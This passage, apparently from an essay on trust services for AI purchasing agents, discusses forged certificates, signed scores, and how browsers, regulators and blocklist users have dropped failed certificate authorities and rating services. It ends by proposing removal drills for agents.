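| Defence | Authority hacked or careless | Registry hijacked | Traffic diverted to pass an authority's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests from several locations | No | No | Usually |
| DNSSEC with a certificate fingerprint | Yes | No | Yes |
| Required log entries | Only if the forger avoids the logs | Only if the forger avoids the logs | Only if the forger avoids the logs |
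| Pinned key | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Signed answers, checked with a stored key | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Google also urges domain owners to publish CAA records, which name the authorities allowed to issue certificates for a domain. These records reduce the number of authorities that could make a mistake. But like the fingerprint, they are stored in DNS, so an attacker who controls a domain's DNS can probably change them.

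### Who has to watch the logs

A log exposes a false certificate only if someone who can tell it is false checks the log. That person is usually the owner of the name, and even an expert owner can miss the certificate. Cloudflare runs a log and alerts its customers to suspicious certificates, yet more than 18 months passed between Fina's first certificate for Cloudflare's 1.1.1.1 service and the first public report. Cloudflare's alert system did not cover certificates for IP addresses. It also produced too many alerts to review by hand, so the company had not turned them on for all its domains.

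Outsiders eventually noticed the certificates, and someone posted about them on a technology forum on 1 September 2025. Cloudflare's staff misjudged two private reports before a message to a public mailing list reached the right team on 3 September. Microsoft blocked the certificates about nine hours after Cloudflare told it. The discovery was partly luck, because most DNS programs do not require certificates to be logged and Fina could have left these out of the logs.

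After the registry hijacks, Google searched the logs for other victims and blocked the false certificates issued for them too. But Fadda reports that Google cannot guarantee it found them all. An outsider cannot easily tell a false certificate from one that a small Ghanaian company ordered itself.

The logs also need supervision. In *Update to Chrome's CT Log Policy*, DeBlasio (2025) announced clearer expectations for how log operators should detect and respond to their own failures, and how Chrome is likely to react.

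The operator of a trust service should therefore monitor certificates issued for every name and numerical address it uses, including retired ones. It should also pay an outside monitor, in case its own alerts fail as Cloudflare's did. A forger can still do some damage even if detected quickly. Suppose a forger diverts a tenth of 10,000 purchasing agents, each of which places one $500 order a day. If the monitor takes 12 hours to spot the certificate and get it blocked, the forger will influence about 500 orders, worth $250,000 in total.

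### Answers that agents can verify anywhere

Signed answers remove most of this dependence on the connection. The owner confirms the trust service's public key through a separate channel and installs it in the agent once. The agent then uses it to check the signature on every answer, so any server can deliver the answer. The valve supplier could pass on its own score, much as agents registered with ANS can supply receipts that others verify offline. An attacker who controls the DNS, the route and the certificate can't forge a signed answer, though they can still block real ones.

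The service should sign each score together with the supplier's identifier, the date and an expiry time. If it signed only "93", a forger could copy an honest supplier's score and attach it to a dishonest supplier. The date and expiry time limit how long a forger can reuse a score issued before a supplier was downgraded.

Everything now depends on the signing key, and the DigiNotar case shows how to protect it. DigiNotar kept its keys in a separate hardware device, and the intruder could misuse a key only while it was activated with a smartcard held by staff. The smartcard for one group of authorities, which served retail card payments, reportedly stayed in a vault throughout the intrusion, so their keys were probably safe even though the intruder controlled their server.

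A trust service that signs thousands of live scores an hour must keep the key that signs them online, but it could keep a main key in a vault. Once a day, it could take out the main key to sign the full list of scores and a new live key that expires the next day. An intruder who took over the live key could then forge scores for a day at most, unless the intruder still had access when the service issued the next live key. For large orders, an agent could require the live score to agree with the daily list, or wait for the next list if it did not.

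If the service loses its key or has to replace it in a hurry, every agent that knows only the old key would reject genuine answers. Installing a backup key in the agents in advance avoids this, provided the service stores that key separately from the main one. An outdated key is still safer than an outdated address, because agents with an old key would merely stop, whereas they would have trusted whoever bought the old address.

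These checks don't show that the answer is true. If fake reviews have poisoned the service's data, or a supplier has bribed its staff, the service will still sign a score of 93 with its genuine key, and every check will succeed. An agent should treat the signature as proof of who issued the score and look for separate evidence that the score is right.

### Testing agents and monitors

On a closed network, testers could run a copy of a trust service that gives a dummy supplier a score of 93. They would try to make popular agent programs accept the copy, using look-alike and expired names, false DNS answers, diverted routes, certificates missing from the logs, and old or altered signatures. For each method, they would record how often agents placed an order when they checked only the connection and when they also checked signatures. If a program rejected 300 independent attempts in a row, its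 true acceptance rate would probably be below 1%.

Detection needs a separate test on the open internet. The operator of a trust service could order a certificate for its own domain from an authority it does not normally use, without telling its security staff or outside monitor, and measure how long anyone takes to report it. The likely loss is that time multiplied by the value of the orders a forger could influence each hour. If the agents' owners cannot bear that loss, watching the logs is not enough, and agents should refuse any answer without a valid signature.

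## Can a failed service be dropped?

If an agent's owner stops using a trust service because it is corrupt, careless or under an intruder's control, the agent is also cut off from the honest suppliers the service vouched for. A service that vouched for one dishonest supplier has usually vouched for thousands of honest ones. A second service is little help if the honest suppliers have never registered with it.

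Suppose 10,000 purchasing agents place one order each a day, and 3,000 of those orders go to suppliers approved by a service that has started to fail. As in the outage example, a good deal brings $20 and a bad one loses $1,000. If 1% of the service's approvals are bad, the agents lose $30,000 a day to fraud but make $59,400 from honest suppliers, so on any one day they do better by keeping it. If *s* is the share of those honest suppliers that another accepted service has also approved, dropping the failed service pays once its share of bad approvals exceeds:

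(1 − *s*)*G* / [(1 − *s*)*G* + *L*]

With no overlap, this is about 2%. If 90% of the honest suppliers have a second approval and the bad ones do not, it is 0.2%. The formula covers only the next day. Honest suppliers can eventually find a new service, while the failed one may keep approving fraudsters, so owners usually have to decide how quickly to drop the failed service.

### How browsers dropped certificate authorities

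The certificate authority DigiNotar was small enough for browsers to drop quickly. CIO reported that it had issued 57,956 certificates in the Netherlands. Microsoft and Mozilla withdrew their trust within a week of the public learning about its false Google certificate. Mozilla's *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* (2011) lists DigiNotar's failure to report the intrusion among the reasons. Comodo, another authority with a security failure that year, remained trusted because it had contained and reported the problem immediately. Treating the two differently is sensible, because authorities would hide their mistakes if every one led to removal.

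Removing DigiNotar still hurt honest users. Dutch agencies could replace website certificates within days, but many of their computers also used DigiNotar's certificates to connect to one another. The vehicle registration agency could not switch alone, because the police, insurers and every other connected business had to change at the same time. At the government's request, Microsoft delayed its full block in the Netherlands by a week (Forstrom, 2011, *More on Microsoft's response to the DigiNotar compromise*). Trading agents are more like these automatic links than like a person with a browser, who may be able to click past a warning.

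Symantec was much harder to drop. In a March 2017 proposal, Google noted that Symantec had issued more than 30% of valid certificates as of January 2015 and that its certificates accounted for 42% of Firefox's certificate checks. An investigation that began with 127 suspect certificates had grown to cover at least 30,000. Google argued that if Symantec were removed immediately, people would see so many errors that they would learn to ignore security warnings.

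Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) set out a gradual removal of trust in Symantec's certificates, which ended in October 2018, 21 months after the first public report. Symantec's successor, DigiCert, offered free replacements, but Mozilla's *Delaying Further Symantec TLS Certificate Distrust* reports that well over 1% of the million most popular websites still had the old certificates as the deadline approached, so Mozilla postponed its own final step.

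Google used a gentler method for Entrust called dated distrust, which means refusing only what a service issues after a set date. *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (Google, June 2024) cited six years of broken rules and unmet promises. Chrome would refuse Entrust certificates issued after 11 November 2024 and accept older ones until they expired, so website owners could change authority at their next renewal. Chrome takes the date from the transparency log's receipt, so an authority cannot evade the cut-off by backdating a certificate.

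| Authority | Indication of size | Time from public report or notice to cut-off | What Chrome or other browsers refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| DigiNotar, 2011 | 57,956 certificates | Days | Everything |
| Symantec, 2017–18 | Over 30% of valid certificates in 2015 | 21 months | Everything, in stages |
| Entrust, 2024 | Large commercial authority | 4½ months | New certificates |
| Chunghwa Telecom, 2025 | Taiwanese government sites, among others | 2 months | New certificates |
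| Firmaprofesional, 2026 | 948 unexpired website certificates | 12 weeks | New certificates |
| eMudhra, 2026 | Over 60 million certificates of all kinds | Same day | Everything signed with eight exposed keys |

Size does not fully explain the differences in speed. Browsers acted fastest when outsiders held false certificates or could make them, and more slowly when an authority had only broken rules. Blocking eMudhra's keys also carried unusually little risk of disruption. According to *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise*, the transparency logs held no certificates signed with those keys, so the block should not have broken any website that Chrome or Firefox would have accepted.

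### The removals of 2025 and 2026

Dated distrust has become Chrome's usual method. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2025) announced it for the certificate authorities Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock, with a cut-off of 31 July. Most of the recent removals, however, are routine rather than punishments. Mozilla's *CA/Root CA Lifecycles* explains that Mozilla stops trusting a root for websites once its key is more than 15 years old. Wilson (2026), in *Mozilla News*, listed 13 full root removals, 11 withdrawals of website trust and one case of dated distrust for that spring. Chrome also planned to stop accepting new website certificates from three DigiCert roots on 1 July 2026, because its rules now require roots that serve only websites.

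Firmaprofesional, a Spanish authority, lost its place under the same rule. Its root also supported other services, such as timestamps, and revoking the offending certificates would have interrupted them. clopez (2026) says in *Firmaprofesional*, a public incident report, that the authority moved its website business to DigiCert and left 948 certificates to expire. A critic replied that it had ignored warnings since 2024 and was now letting the violation "time out". The criticism is fair, because dated distrust spares the authority as well as its honest customers, and an authority that knows browsers will be lenient has less reason to fix problems early.

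Dated distrust also fails against stolen keys, because the dangerous certificates may already exist or a thief can backdate new ones. eMudhra's keys therefore needed an immediate block. Apple's *About the compromised eMudhra intermediate CAs* (2026) explains that a second authority, Sectigo, had also vouched for eMudhra's website keys. Removing only eMudhra's own root would have left those keys trusted through Sectigo.

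Apple blocked the keys on 19 October and one of eMudhra's roots four days later. eSecurity Planet's *Chrome Removes eMudhra Root* (2026) reports that Chrome was also removing a root, so affected customers had to replace their certificates. eMudhra has since decided to leave the global market for website certificates, according to Slashdot's *As eMudhra Exits Cert Business, Users Face New PKI Trust Decisions* (2026).

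### Who may order a removal

Google, Apple, Microsoft and Mozilla make most of these decisions. At Mozilla, an appointed official and a group of peers decide, and a certificate authority that disagrees can appeal to another body within Firefox. When Mozilla dropped DigiNotar, one commenter accused it of acting as judge, jury and executioner. Daniel Veditz of Mozilla answered that DigiNotar had no right to a place in Firefox, and that anyone who disagreed could use another browser. Users can do that, but a website's owner cannot choose which browser its visitors use. Google also runs its own certificate authority, so it can remove competitors. Google and Mozilla usually publish their evidence, which at least lets outsiders check their reasons.

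The European Union has limited this power. Its revised eIDAS regulation, adopted in 2024, requires browsers to recognise "qualified" website certificates and display the owner's legal identity. These certificates come from authorities that member states supervise. Supporters wanted Europeans to see who runs a website, and did not want American companies to decide which authorities browsers trust. Mozilla and hundreds of security researchers objected that browsers might have to keep trusting an authority that a government had misused to intercept its citizens' traffic.

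The final text is a compromise. Its preamble leaves browser makers free to choose how they secure connections. They may also act against particular certificates if they have substantiated concerns about a security breach, but they must report it. If the national supervisor investigates and lets the authority keep its status, the supervisor can ask the browser maker to end the measures.

DigiNotar's history supports the browser makers. Mozilla at first kept trusting the certificates DigiNotar issued for the Dutch state because the government's security team judged them safe. The government withdrew that judgement within days, after an audit. But a government can have good reasons to ask for time. When Taiwan asked Mozilla in March 2025 to delay retiring an old Chunghwa root, it was already getting about 12,000 new certificates for government websites from two authorities. Wilson (2025), in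 *Postponement of Removal of Websites Trust Bit for ePKI Root CA*, agreed to a delay of two or three months.

### Ratings written into law

Laws made credit ratings even harder to drop. From 1975, US financial rules used ratings from "nationally recognized" agencies to decide how much capital brokers needed, and later what money market funds, banks and others could hold. An investor who no longer trusted Moody's could not ignore its ratings if a regulator used them to set that investor's limits.

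In 2010, section 939A of the Dodd-Frank Act required federal agencies to remove references to credit ratings from their rules and substitute other standards. The regulator of national banks, for example, now requires banks to judge for themselves whether a bond's issuer can pay, though they may still consult ratings. The law does not bind the state regulators who supervise insurers, and they still use ratings to set capital requirements. It also does not change private contracts or investment mandates that name particular rating agencies.

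The evidence that reliance fell is therefore much weaker than the evidence that the rules changed. The same three agencies still dominate the market. That may be because investors find their ratings useful, but habit and old contracts would have the same effect.

Events that summer showed how deeply the ratings were built into securities rules. Another part of the Dodd-Frank Act made agencies liable for ratings quoted in official offering documents, and the agencies refused to let issuers quote them. The rules required those ratings in the documents for many asset-backed bonds, so new public sales stopped. The US Securities and Exchange Commission had to waive the requirement within days.

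### Blocklists that nobody stopped asking

Email blocklists are easy to stop using, but many administrators never do. A mail server sends the blocklist service the address of each computer that tries to deliver mail, and may refuse the mail if the address is listed. Administrators often set up these checks once and forget about them.

Some operators tried to drive these users away by listing every address on the internet. Osirusoft did so in 2003, during attacks on its servers. ORDB closed in 2006 but still received so many queries in 2008 that it did the same. Mail servers that rejected every address on either list began to refuse all mail. AHBL also listed every address in January 2015, but CircleID's *When DNSBLs Go Bad* (2015) reports that this did little to reduce the queries.

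Lewis and Sergeant (2012), in *DNSBL Practice*, published as RFC 6471, set out a better way to close:

- Announce the closure widely, preferably at least a month ahead.
- Never list the whole internet.
- Direct queries to addresses where no server exists, so that they time out without burdening anyone else.
- Keep the domain name registered indefinitely, so that no stranger can start answering.

John Levine, who wrote the CircleID article and runs a small blocklist, doubts that timeouts are enough, because administrators ignored the long delays Levine introduced for misdirected queries. Levine would have mail software test the blocklists it uses. By convention, a working blocklist always lists the test address 127.0.0.2 and never lists 127.0.0.1. If a mail server checked both addresses once a week and stopped using any list that gave a wrong answer, it would drop lists that no longer responded,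 lists that had closed by listing everyone, and expired domains whose new owners answered every query the same way.

A trust service could publish two dummy suppliers, one that must always pass and one that must always fail. Checking both would expose a fault that gave every supplier the same score, but not a forger, who could give the correct answer for each.

### What agents would need

Suppliers need to be able to leave a service without losing their names and records. *ARD Specification* comes closest to allowing this, because a supplier's description stays on its own domain whichever search service it leaves. Under ANS, a supplier also keeps its domain name but would need a new registration and identity certificate. Its history would stay in the old log, which is a problem if the log's operator failed. ERC-8004 keeps reviews public, but they do not transfer well between blockchains.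 Rodriguez's scheme is the weakest in this respect, because an agent that changes its trust root also changes its name.

A second service has to be in daily use before the first one fails. Taiwan's double certificates meet this requirement. Izenpe, another Spanish authority, shows the risk of having only a plan for a replacement. It hired Entrust in 2023 to build its replacement system, and in 2025 it was still asking browsers for another year. ANS allows several registration authorities, but its April draft starts with one. Without waiting for the standards to change, a manufacturer can now require its regular suppliers to hold approvals from two services.

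Agents could also apply dated distrust to ratings, by accepting a careless rater's old approvals until they expire and refusing new ones. This requires dates the rater cannot alter, which ERC-8004's records have because the blockchain dates them. ANS log entries are also dated, but the dates are less reliable when one company runs both the registration authority and the log. Neither standard seems to have a rule for who should set the cut-off date.

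Someone must have the authority to order a removal, and the order must reach every program that uses the service. Zhang and colleagues' Agent Root would have this authority over registries. Agent Name Service has a steering committee for technical direction, governance and "escalated decisions", but its home page does not mention expelling a failed registration authority. The developers of popular agent software will probably decide which services to drop, as browser makers do. Each company should at least name a person who can remove a service from its own agents, and keep a list of the programs that would need the change.

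Rehearsal is the easiest requirement to meet. Chrome lets administrators simulate a future cut-off on their own computers, and Firefox's test version refused Symantec's certificates months before the main version did. Mozilla's *CA/Root Store Policy Archive* records that, since September 2025, every authority has had to maintain and test a plan for mass revocation. Authorities need such plans even when no attacker is involved. *403 643 сертификата — в мусор* (Antipov, 2026) reports that in October 2026 a documentation error at GoDaddy, which also runs the main ANS registry, invalidated 403,643 certificates and left government websites with browser warnings. ANS provides software for running a registration authority and log locally, so developers could practise moving an agent between two of them, but nothing suggests that the project requires this.

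### A removal drill

Owners can test whether they could drop a service by briefly dropping it for some of their agents. They would randomly choose 5% of their purchasing agents and, for a week, make those agents refuse everything that relied on the largest service, while the others carried on as usual for comparison. With 10,000 agents, the test would cover 3,500 orders, about 1,050 of them to suppliers the service had approved. That is enough to estimate *s*, the share with a usable second approval, to within about three percentage points if the orders are independent. The owners should also record how many orders failed for other reasons, such as a program that ignored the removal, and how long each failure took to fix.

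A second group could refuse only approvals issued after the drill starts, to measure how much disruption is avoided by still accepting older ones. A drill this small can't show whether the remaining services could handle every agent at once, so their operators should test that separately with simulated queries. If the results show that dropping the service breaks even when 2% of its approvals are bad, but the owners would want to leave at 0.5%, they should have more suppliers approved by other services before this one fails.
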